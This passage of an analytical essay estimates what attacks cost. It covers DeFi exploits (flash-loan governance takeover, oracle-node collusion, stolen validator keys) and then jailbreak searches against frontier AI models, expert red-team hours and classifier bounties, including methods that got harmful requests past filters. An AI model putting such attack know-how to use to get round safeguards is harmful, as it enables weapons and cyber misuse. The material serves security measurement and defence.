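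The judge also found no material misrepresentation on the wire fraud charge. Mango had no terms of service, and he saw no evidence that anyone using its "borrow" function had to repay, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Prosecutors argued in their December 2025 appeal that Mango's user guide did set conditions, including interest payments.

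The ruling leaves open whether everything a protocol's code permits is legal. Law360's *3 Rulings Show Hurdles to Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (2025) notes that the court judged the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, and did not consider Mango's design relevant to them. The code is therefore an unreliable defence for an attacker, but a protocol's designers cannot count on a conviction when they estimate the attacker's expected cost.

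### Borrowing the capital

Eisenberg needed his own money because he had to keep the price high for many minutes on exchanges outside Mango. An attacker who can finish within a single transaction can use a flash loan instead.

Beanstalk, a protocol that issued a currency pegged to the dollar, let its depositors vote on how to use its funds. In April 2022, an attacker took out flash loans of about $1 billion, deposited the money and gained more than two thirds of the votes, enough to approve an emergency proposal that sent Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. The attacker then repaid the loans, all in the same transaction. The protocol lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept about $77 million. Even at a fee of 0.1%, borrowing $1 billion would have cost only $1 million, which the attacker could have paid from the stolen funds.

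Estimating the cost of an attack on Beanstalk from the deposits needed to win a vote would have given a figure of hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure would have been correct for the capital required but almost irrelevant to the attack's cost, because votes counted as soon as the money arrived and the attacker needed to hold it only for an instant. A rule that deposits carry no votes until the next block would have ruled out flash loans, as averaging a price over time does, because the attacker would have had to hold the money for longer than a flash loan lasts.

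Albert reports that in January 2026 an attacker used a $280 million flash loan to distort the price of Makina Finance's shares and took $4.1 million from a pool of about $5 million. The loan was 68 times the amount stolen, and few people would have risked that much of their own money for such a return.

### Shifting a price within the oracle's guarantee

Mango's oracle relied on three exchanges. Larger oracle networks combine reports from many independent computers, called nodes. Chainlink's feed for the price of ether takes the median of reports from 31 nodes. If at most ten nodes are dishonest, the protocol guarantees that the result lies between the lowest and highest prices reported by honest nodes.

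Zhai, Zhang and colleagues show in *Validity Is Not Enough* (NDSS 2026) that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. They collected 84,097 sets of reports that Chainlink's nodes had submitted since 2021 and excluded those that were incomplete or might contain faulty values, leaving 72,711. In the most extreme case, the honest reports ranged from $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, a spread equal to 13% of the median. The market was moving quickly at the time, and the nodes used different data sources.

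Zhai and colleagues then simulated what ten colluding nodes could have done in each of these rounds. By reporting prices that were much too high or too low, the nodes could have shifted the median by as much as 3.6% on average, depending on where their true reports would have fallen in the list. If one of them was also the leader, the node that collects the reports in a given round, it could leave out some of the reports that would have moved the median the other way. This raised the maximum expected shift to 8.47%. In every case, the price stayed within the guaranteed range.

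These results are for the most volatile moments. In nine rounds out of ten, even a dishonest leader would have raised the price by less than 0.5% on average, which is about the change that triggers a new report from Chainlink. But an attacker could wait for a volatile moment, which is also when many liquidations happen. In a liquidation, someone repays the debt of a borrower whose collateral has lost too much value and takes the collateral at a discount. In one volatile round, 13 liquidations took place on the lending service Aave. If a dishonest leader had lowered the price, the liquidators would have received about $490,000 more in ether on average.

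A second estimate concerns the Ethereum Name Service, which uses the price to convert its dollar fees into ether. Manipulating every relevant round over about three years would have changed its revenue by roughly $390,000 to $3.3 million. These figures hold only if the dishonest nodes cheat throughout that period without losing their places.

The study assumes ten dishonest nodes, so it measures the possible profit but not the cost of corrupting them. There is no deposit or market price from which to calculate that cost, because Chainlink chooses the nodes and outsiders cannot join the price feeds. A designer who counted only the cost of breaking the guarantee, which would take at least eleven nodes, would overlook that an attacker with ten could already make money.

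Allowing for fewer dishonest nodes would reduce the shift. In a related simulation, the largest expected upward shift was 7.85% with ten dishonest nodes and 2.83% with six. Zhai and colleagues also propose replacing the median with a rule that limits how far dishonest nodes can move the price within the honest range. In their test, the rule used about 5% more on-chain computation, but its limit holds only if fewer than a quarter of the nodes are dishonest.

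### Stolen keys and compromised suppliers

Ronin was a blockchain built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. A bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains, connected it to Ethereum. Any five of nine validators could approve a withdrawal. In March 2022, attackers obtained five validators' keys and withdrew ether and USDC worth about $620 million. No one noticed the theft for six days.

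The attackers did not need to buy influence over the network, bribe a validator or put up a deposit. Slashing would not have deterred them, because a protocol can identify the key that signed a fraudulent message but not who used it. It would have confiscated the deposits of the validators whose keys had been stolen. The one-third bound on the cost of corruption assumes that whoever misbehaves also owns the deposit.

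In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. They first compromised a developer's computer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to control a wallet that required several people's approval. The software then showed the people approving a transfer what appeared to be a routine transaction. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit is a conventional exchange rather than a DeFi protocol, but Safe's wallets are also common in DeFi.

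Neither theft required capital comparable to the amount stolen. The attackers put in time and paid whatever it cost to gain access, but the public ledger doesn't record either amount.

The largest DeFi thefts of 2026 followed the same pattern. Albert lists eight incidents up to July that involved outside services on which a protocol depended:

| Protocol | How the attacker obtained the money | Amount taken |
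|---|---|---|
| KelpDAO | Compromised servers that supplied data to an outside verifier | $292 million |
| Drift | Gained privileged control and set a false price for a worthless token | $285 million |
| Ostium | Submitted false price reports with valid credentials | About $24 million |
| YieldBlox | Moved the price in a market that had lost its liquidity | $10.2 million |
| Bonzo Finance | Used a flaw in how an oracle checked price reports | $9 million |
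| Summer.fi | Took advantage of an outdated valuation | $6 million |
| Makina Finance | Moved a price with a flash loan | $4.1 million |
| Balance Protocol | Supplied a false Bitcoin price to the oracle | $0.9 million |

KelpDAO relied on a single verifier to confirm that tokens had been destroyed on one blockchain before it released them on another. Attackers deceived that verifier, and nobody else checked its message. In both the Drift and Mango attacks, someone borrowed real assets against collateral with an inflated price. But Drift's attackers controlled the oracle that set the price, so market depth offered no protection.

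### How much of the loss follows each route?

Attackers took about $631 million in the eight incidents, 91% of it from KelpDAO and Drift. Only the YieldBlox and Makina attackers used trades or borrowed capital to move a price, and they took a combined $14.3 million, or 2% of the total.

These shares depend on how the categories are defined. Albert counts an incident as "oracle-related" if the attacker manipulated a price feed, used stolen signing keys, exploited a flaw in verification or used a false price for collateral. Under that definition, more than half of the $631 million is oracle-related, mostly because the definition includes Drift. Albert selected incidents involving outside dependencies and wrote for Carbon DeFi, a trading service that advertises its lack of them, so the list is not a sample of all DeFi losses. It ends on July 23, 2026, the date of Albert's article.

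The blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that DeFi protocols lost $403.2 million in 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, as quoted in DSHR's Blog's *The Oracle Problem* (2023). QuillAudits' *Oracle Failures in DeFi* puts total crypto thefts that year at $3.8 billion, so oracle manipulation accounted for about 11% of the losses. Ronin alone lost more than all 41 attacks combined. Chainalysis's figure does not separate attackers who used their own money from those who took out flash loans, so the share that followed the full modelled path may have been smaller still.

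Chainalysis also found that bridges accounted for 64% of 2022's losses by mid-October, as reported in FXStreet's *2022 to be the biggest year for hacking* (2022). This figure groups thefts by target rather than by method. Ronin's loss counts as a bridge theft, though its cause was stolen keys, and another bridge might have lost its money to a software bug. Someone deciding whether to deepen a market, raise deposits or improve key security needs the losses broken down by method.

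### What post-mortems can establish

Few other areas of security have loss records as good as DeFi's, because anyone can follow a transfer on a public blockchain, while an ordinary company can often keep a theft private. The five transfers that Bitquery identified in the first Ethereum Classic attack add up to exactly the 807,260 coins that OKEx reported. Dollar values are less exact because the prices of the stolen assets keep changing. The CFTC valued Eisenberg's withdrawals at $114 million, the SEC at $116 million, and DL News at about $110 million.

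What attackers did is less completely recorded than what they took. Bitquery could reconstruct the Ethereum Classic attack because a bug in one version of the network's software had preserved the public record that the attacker replaced. Some observers had initially guessed that a miner had merely lost its internet connection. OKEx uncovered the attacker's preparation by examining its own accounts. In the Mango case, exchange trading records show the cost of moving the price, and a chat published by a journalist shows Eisenberg's doubts about liquidity.

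Preparation is therefore the cost most likely to be missing. The Ethereum Classic attacker began at least a month ahead, and Eisenberg said he had looked at several lending platforms before Mango. Nobody has estimated the cost of that time. Preparation may have been most of what the Ronin and Bybit thefts cost the attackers.

Most failed attempts are also missing from the reports. For example, the victim of an unsuccessful flash-loan attack may never notice it. Schechter's cost to break is an expected cost, so it has to include failed attempts. If an attack costs $100,000 to try and works one time in ten, the expected cost of a success is $1 million, but a post-mortem of the successful attempt would show only $100,000.

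Post-mortems also leave out attacks that nobody tried because they would have been unprofitable. A protocol may have no post-mortem because its security calculation is correct, or because it is weak and nobody has examined it closely. The reports on Ethereum Classic and Mango show that the models can identify a system that costs too little to attack, but the reports cannot confirm Budish's $12.5 billion estimate for Bitcoin, because nobody has attacked Bitcoin in this way.

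## What does automated testing say it costs to jailbreak a model?

Automated testing of an AI model can log every attempt and its cost, including the failed attempts that reports on DeFi attacks rarely record. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four leading models this way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) puts the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

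The first two figures come from jailbreaks that worked, so they are upper bounds on what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools must spend. The third is a proposed lower bound, which is much harder to support.

### How FAR.AI ran the test

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into candidate jailbreaks. The techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations, far too many to run, so the team drew 1,000 candidates at random. An experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice. The team wrote every message in advance, so no candidate adapted to a model's replies.

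The tests used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half made the harmful intent more obvious. Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost every request. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of the 360 at least once in ten tries, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

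An automated grader counted an answer as a success only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject, and contained at least half the harmful details on a checklist written for that request. Simpler grading no longer works well, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of an interview with FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave. OpenAI now trains its models to give cooperative-sounding answers that omit the dangerous part, and a grader that checks only for a willing tone would count these as jailbreaks.

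Running all 1,500 candidates on all 360 requests would have taken more than two million attempts across the four models, so FAR.AI screened them in three stages. It first tested each candidate on eight requests per domain and kept it in that domain if it worked on at least four. It tested the remaining candidates on 24 new requests, again requiring success on half, and then tested those that passed on all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI called a candidate a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests, or 54 of the 72.

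| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-built candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 |

There were only half as many expert candidates as random ones, so the counts understate how much better the expert's did. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates worked in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. The $58 and $278 figures are for the random search, so they are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would have to spend.

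### Average cost and the cost of the first jailbreak

The $58 is the average cost of finding one jailbreak that worked against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. FAR.AI calculated it by dividing what it spent on the random search against that model by the 63 jailbreaks the search found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's announcement, describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The results don't support that description, because no candidate was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology and the jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in only one domain.

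The announcement also gives a figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. An average for one domain can be lower than the overall average because a jailbreak that works in three domains counts once in each domain but only once in the total.

*TRACE* (2026) uses a similar average, dividing an attacker's average budget per harmful request by the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. An attack that makes ten attempts per request and succeeds on a fifth of requests needs 50 attempts per success. Dividing that figure by the one for the same model without its defence gives the factor by which the defence raises the budget needed per success.

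An attacker may need only one jailbreak, however, and has to be confident that it is reliable. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the expected cost of finding and confirming the first one. They consider an attacker who gives each candidate a quick screening test and another who tests every candidate in full:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
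|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | none found | none found | none found | none found |

The choice of measure can change which domain looks weakest. The announcement calls cyber Grok 4.5's weakest domain because jailbreaks there cost $24 on average. But cyber has the highest estimated cost for a first jailbreak among the four domains where FAR.AI found one. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks resembled each other, which raises the estimate for the first jailbreak but doesn't affect the average.

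### The cost formula

The second estimate multiplies four factors:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × D

The first, c, is the average price of one attempt, based on the amount of text processed and the developer's price for it.

The expression in brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. The attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails more than half of them. A share s of candidates passes, and the attacker tests each of these further, bringing its total to 103 attempts including the first eight. If one candidate in ten passes, the average is 17.5 attempts, compared with 103 without the screen. This is why screening makes such a difference in the table.

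The 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. Suppose the attacker wants to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. With 103 attempts, a test can accept the better one 80% of the time while accepting the weaker one only 5% of the time. Distinguishing 80% from 75% would take about four times as many attempts. However, the formula sets the pass mark at only 78 successes out of 103. A jailbreak that works 75% of the time would reach that about half the time, so the attacker in the formula is less careful than the sample size suggests.

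The third factor, n / W, is the number of candidates the attacker expects to try, where n is the number in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test. With 1,000 candidates and a W of 50, the attacker would try 20 on average. Before calculating W, Timm and colleagues adjust each candidate's success rate, counting 50% or lower as zero and 90% or higher as fully reliable, with a sliding scale in between. They found that the shape of this scale hardly affects the result.

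The last factor, D, corrects for near-duplicates. Suppose ten jailbreaks work against each of two models, but those against the first are variations on one idea and those against the second are ten separate ideas. Timm and colleagues regard the second model as more exposed and therefore cheaper to break. They measure the overlap between two candidates by dividing the number of techniques the two share by the number that appear in either, leaving out techniques common to all candidates. Ten equally good candidates with nothing in common count as ten distinct jailbreaks, and D is 1. If every pair has an overlap of one half, the ten count as about 1.8, and D is 5.5.

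With invented values of 10 cents per attempt, 17.5 attempts per candidate, 20 candidates and a D of 2, the estimated cost would be $70.

The correction for near-duplicates does not fit the rest of the formula well. The formula assumes that the attacker tries candidates from the pool in random order and stops at the first that passes. The expected number of tries then depends only on how many candidates work, not on how similar they are. Similarity would matter if the developer could block a jailbreak and all similar ones at once, but the formula does not include this kind of blocking. The correction may therefore make Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look more expensive to break than they are.

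The dollar amounts also depend on how certain the attacker wants to be. When Timm and colleagues varied the difference that the full test must detect, the sample size ranged from 21 to 441 attempts, and the cost changed roughly in proportion. The models' ranking stayed the same under every setting tested, so the researchers describe the figures as a relative comparison, rather than an absolute price, for attackers who lack FAR.AI's tools.

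### What "more than $14,200" means

No candidate worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. For these models, Timm and colleagues replace W with an upper limit based on the rule of three. If n random draws all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce n straight failures only about 5% of the time.

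For 1,000 random candidates, the rule gives a success rate of at most 0.3%. At that rate, up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be jailbreaks. Someone drawing at random would need at least 333 tries on average to find one. Multiplying 333 by the dollar cost of testing one candidate gives a lower bound on the average cost of such a search.

Timm and colleagues claim more than this when they write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k to find it". Their bound is on the average cost, and some lucky attackers will spend less. If 0.3% of candidates worked, one attacker in ten would find a jailbreak within the first 35 tries, at about a tenth of the average cost. The announcement is worded more carefully, saying that an attacker would likely need to spend over $14,000 to find one "in this way".

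The bound also doesn't cover attackers who choose their candidates well. Against the two weaker models, the expert's candidates were 12 and 26 times as likely to work as random ones. All 500 of the expert's candidates failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good evidence that these models are harder to break. But the rule of three applies to random samples, and these candidates were one person's choices, built largely from the same few techniques.

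FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses or internal workings to improve a jailbreak step by step, because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can work especially well against the best-defended models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested one adaptive attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, against the filters that their employer, Anthropic, had deployed. On three Claude models older than Fable 5, it got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the filters. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a determined expert would need weeks to break the Anthropic and OpenAI models. Neither source gives a dollar cost for adaptive attacks, so the cheapest one could cost more or less than $14,200.

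Grading errors could have hidden some successes, so a candidate's failure to reach the 75% threshold is weaker evidence than it seems. When FAR.AI staff labelled 600 responses by hand, they found that the grader had wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the grader made errors at the same rate for every candidate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%. In biology, where the grader missed a third of real successes, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67%. The miss rate must vary somewhat between candidates, since ten expert-built ones passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3.

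How often the grader misses jailbreaks of the two strongest models is unknown. The labelled responses came from earlier models, including 100 each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A second review found no true jailbreaks among those 200, so they can't be used to measure how often the grader misses one. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors do not affect the comparison between models. That is plausible given how many jailbreaks they found for the other two models, but the $14,200 bound relies on there being no successes.

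The amount is also puzzling. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for both of the strongest models, for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, and for attackers with and without the screening test. Under their formula, the amount should vary with the price of an attempt. It should also be much lower for the attacker who screens, since rejecting a candidate after eight attempts costs far less than testing it 103 times. They do not explain why the figures are identical.

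Other omissions mean an attacker might have to pay more. The estimates cover only what developers charge for running the models, not the work of building the toolkit or the cost of replacing banned accounts. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that account bans are currently weak because resellers make them cheap to get around. He suggested a minimum deposit, which would make each new account more expensive without requiring users to identify themselves.

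### Attackers can choose the weakest model

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that everyone's security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that attackers can reach, because a terrorist who cannot get help from Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5. If several models could provide the same dangerous help, an attacker only has to pay to break the one that is cheapest to break, and strengthening the others does not raise that cost.

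Some open-weight models may be cheaper to jailbreak than any of the four models FAR.AI tested. Those four are all closed, meaning users reach them through the developer's service and cannot download the weights. FAR.AI also tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, according to The Cognitive Revolution. FAR.AI left these models off its first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. Gleave expects that if every US developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

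The argument depends on the weaker model being capable enough for the attacker's task. An attacker who needs help that only the most capable model can give must pay to jailbreak that model, even if others are cheaper to jailbreak. The developer of the most capable model therefore has good reason to strengthen its safeguards even if a competitor does not.

Weak safeguards seem to result mainly from a lack of investment. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes recent improvements to companies' targeted work on safeguards rather than to more capable models. The leaderboard fits this explanation. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up in biology, where Gleave says developers started and where it is easier to separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of biological jailbreaks fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in other domains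 stayed about the same or rose.

More recent results still show large differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon's was 5.7% and 6.2%. In a public competition that month, the rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least resistant. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices, because a successful attempt gets one harmful answer, while the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI priced can get many.

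### Counting attempts and computing operations

Dollar estimates change whenever a developer changes its prices, so some researchers measure an attacker's effort in other units. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) counts attempts. It uses a small number of trials to predict how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on a chosen share of harmful requests, such as 90%. The first-attempt success rate predicts this number poorly, because two attacks with similar first-attempt rates can improve at very different speeds with repeated attempts.

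An attempt can also take far more computing with one method than with another, so Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead. Their count covers the target, any second model that writes the prompts, and the model that judges whether the attack worked. For each number of attempts, up to ten per request, their "risk-compute curve" plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far against the average number of operations used per request.

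The compute-to-50%-risk is the smallest average number of operations at which the curve reaches one half. If it never does, they record the cost as infinite, although this only means that ten attempts were not enough. The table gives the compute-to-50%-risk, in trillions of operations per request, for three types of attack on small open models:

| Model | Search using the weights | Rewriting by a second model | Ready-made templates |
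|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, early training stage | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

On the larger Qwen2.5 model, the weight-based search takes more than 17 times as much computing as the templates. The search needs 20 times as much computing on this model as on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, while the templates need only 2.8 times as much. The smaller increase is the better guide to how much safer the larger model is, because an attacker who wants to save computing would use the templates.

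Safety training raised the cost of jailbreaking Qwen3-4B by about 16% for an attacker who chooses the cheapest of the three attacks. The training made two of the attacks more expensive but made the weight-based search more effective, so that it now reaches 50%. An evaluator who looked only at the weight-based search would conclude that the training had backfired.

Later training can also make a model easier to attack again. Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after the first stage of post-training, in which developers train a model on example answers. By the final version, the cost of the template attack had halved, and its success rate within ten attempts had risen from 50% to 90%. A cost estimate for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

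More compute does not always bring more success. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed jailbreaks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, as an attacker might do to break a closed model. The success rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off at about 15%. The compute needed also depends on the attacker's goal. For Qwen3-4B with safety training, the compute-to-50%-risk differed about fivefold between types of harm and was much lower for cybercrime than for harassment.

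Running the templates on 200 harmful requests took half an hour to an hour on a single graphics card, and even the weight-based search took only three to ten hours, so a shortage of computing would not stop anyone from attacking models of this size. Closed frontier models could differ, but outsiders usually can't count the operations because developers don't usually publish the number of parameters.

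### The jailbreak tax

All of these measures count an answer as a success without checking that it is correct. Timm and colleagues, for example, require answers to be detailed and relevant but do not verify their accuracy. If jailbreaking makes a model less accurate, an attacker must spend more to get a useful answer than to get one that counts as a success, especially if the attacker is a novice who cannot tell good instructions from bad ones.

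Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this loss without having to judge instructions for weapons. They took questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and made models refuse them. They did this by instructing or training the models to avoid the subject, or by rewording the problems to sound dangerous. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

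tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Refusals do not count towards the jailbroken accuracy. If a model normally answers 90% of the questions correctly, but only 45% of those it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

The tax varied greatly among the eight types of jailbreak tested. All of them got the models to answer, but some barely affected accuracy, while the worst reduced it by 92% on mathematics. Training the models to refuse had not destroyed their abilities, since the best jailbreaks recovered nearly all of them. The loss came from the jailbreaks, particularly those that substantially reworded the request.

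Nikolić and colleagues tested older models, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer Claude models, using 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, and five sets of science questions, mainly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. On average, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost only 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. Stronger models were better at interpreting obscurely worded requests, so they had less trouble answering them.

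Even after that loss, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore get better answers from a jailbroken new model than from an older model at full capability.

The average also overstates the tax for an attacker who can choose among jailbreaks. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the adaptive method that got past Anthropic's filters, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. The versions of it that evaded the filters best did not reduce accuracy any more than the others, so Zhu and colleagues found no sign that stronger filters would force attackers to use jailbreaks that do more damage to the answers. They advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss of capability when arguing that a model is safe.

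Timm and colleagues cite this work as showing that the tax "disappears" as models become more capable, which slightly overstates the result. The jailbreaks generally reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions of recall. In a preliminary experiment with Opus 4.6 as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. An attacker who needs a model to carry out a long task may therefore still face a substantial tax, at least with some jailbreaks.

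Jailbreaks that cost more to find may thus be worth much more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system that takes this into account. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system would grade a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

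## What do red-team hours and bounty prices measure?

FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out the labour and skill of whoever designs the attack. Two other kinds of estimate are based on that labour. Testers can record how long skilled people take to break a system, or a developer can offer a reward for breaking it and see whether anyone collects.

### How long experts take

The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, compares two leading models released six months apart. One of the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse of the first model. Finding one for the second model took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

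How long an expert takes to jailbreak a model depends on what attackers already know as well as on the safeguards. The 10-minute jailbreak was already public, so the expert only had to find and apply it, while the second model required a new one. The 10 minutes therefore don't include the hours someone spent inventing the first attack. If someone had published the second attack, the next person could have used it in minutes too, until the developer blocked it.

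In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at the institute runs these tests, describes the time an attack takes as a "pretty rough metric". His team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

In 2026 the institute turned to cyberattacks, including long tasks that a model carries out as an agent:

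| Model | Time the institute's experts needed | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak that also worked in multi-step agent tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Often within hours, over several rounds | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some of which allowed long agent tasks |
| Claude Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single harmful questions |
| Claude Fable 5 | About two more days | Some steps of agent tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |

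These times cannot show whether safeguards have improved since the seven-hour result, because the domain, the tasks and the testers' access all changed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says the institute could read the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse, see the exact wording of the policies and learn immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. A real attacker has none of this access, so an outsider of equal skill would probably need longer. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI had also given the institute versions of its models with some protections removed, and had switched off some enforcement during testing.

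The institute warned that its Fable 5 times do not measure how robust the model is relative to others. It had little time, and some of those hours went into adapting its methods to long agent tasks.

Experience with earlier models also shortens the recorded time. OpenAI notes that many of its outside red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that a testing company, Trajectory Labs, found a jailbreak that let a model with very similar safeguards exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The company had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards. Adapting it took five days, which doesn't include the earlier work that someone starting from nothing would also have had to do.

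Developers also fix the jailbreaks that testers report, so the time to a first jailbreak may describe a system that no longer exists. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. For someone who needs a model's help for months, the time to find a new jailbreak after each fix matters more than the time to find the first. The repeated rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 come closest to measuring this. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute found another in the next round and expected further testing to find more.

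Anthropic expects Fable 5's cyber safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is almost a lower bound on attacker effort, measured in expert days. Outside tests partly support this expectation. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an adaptive method that had worked against Anthropic's biology filters, and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. But the outside companies mostly attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and a few teams cannot represent every top expert.

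A red team's failure to find a jailbreak is harder to use as evidence if we don't know how long the team tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria, but its account of their work doesn't include the hours they spent. Finding none in 500 hours would be much stronger evidence than finding none in five.

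### Large trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has also counted the hours of much larger groups. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The filters are trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by these filters. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, though that prototype also refused many harmless requests.

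Anthropic put a more permissive version online for a week in February 2025. This time 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. Four of them got through all eight levels, each of which had a different forbidden question. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid $55,000 in prizes.

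The successor system did better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that about 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts produced one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. By June 5, 2026, participants in the public bounty for Fable 5's cyber safeguards had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took around 1,000 hours. They had found two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one.

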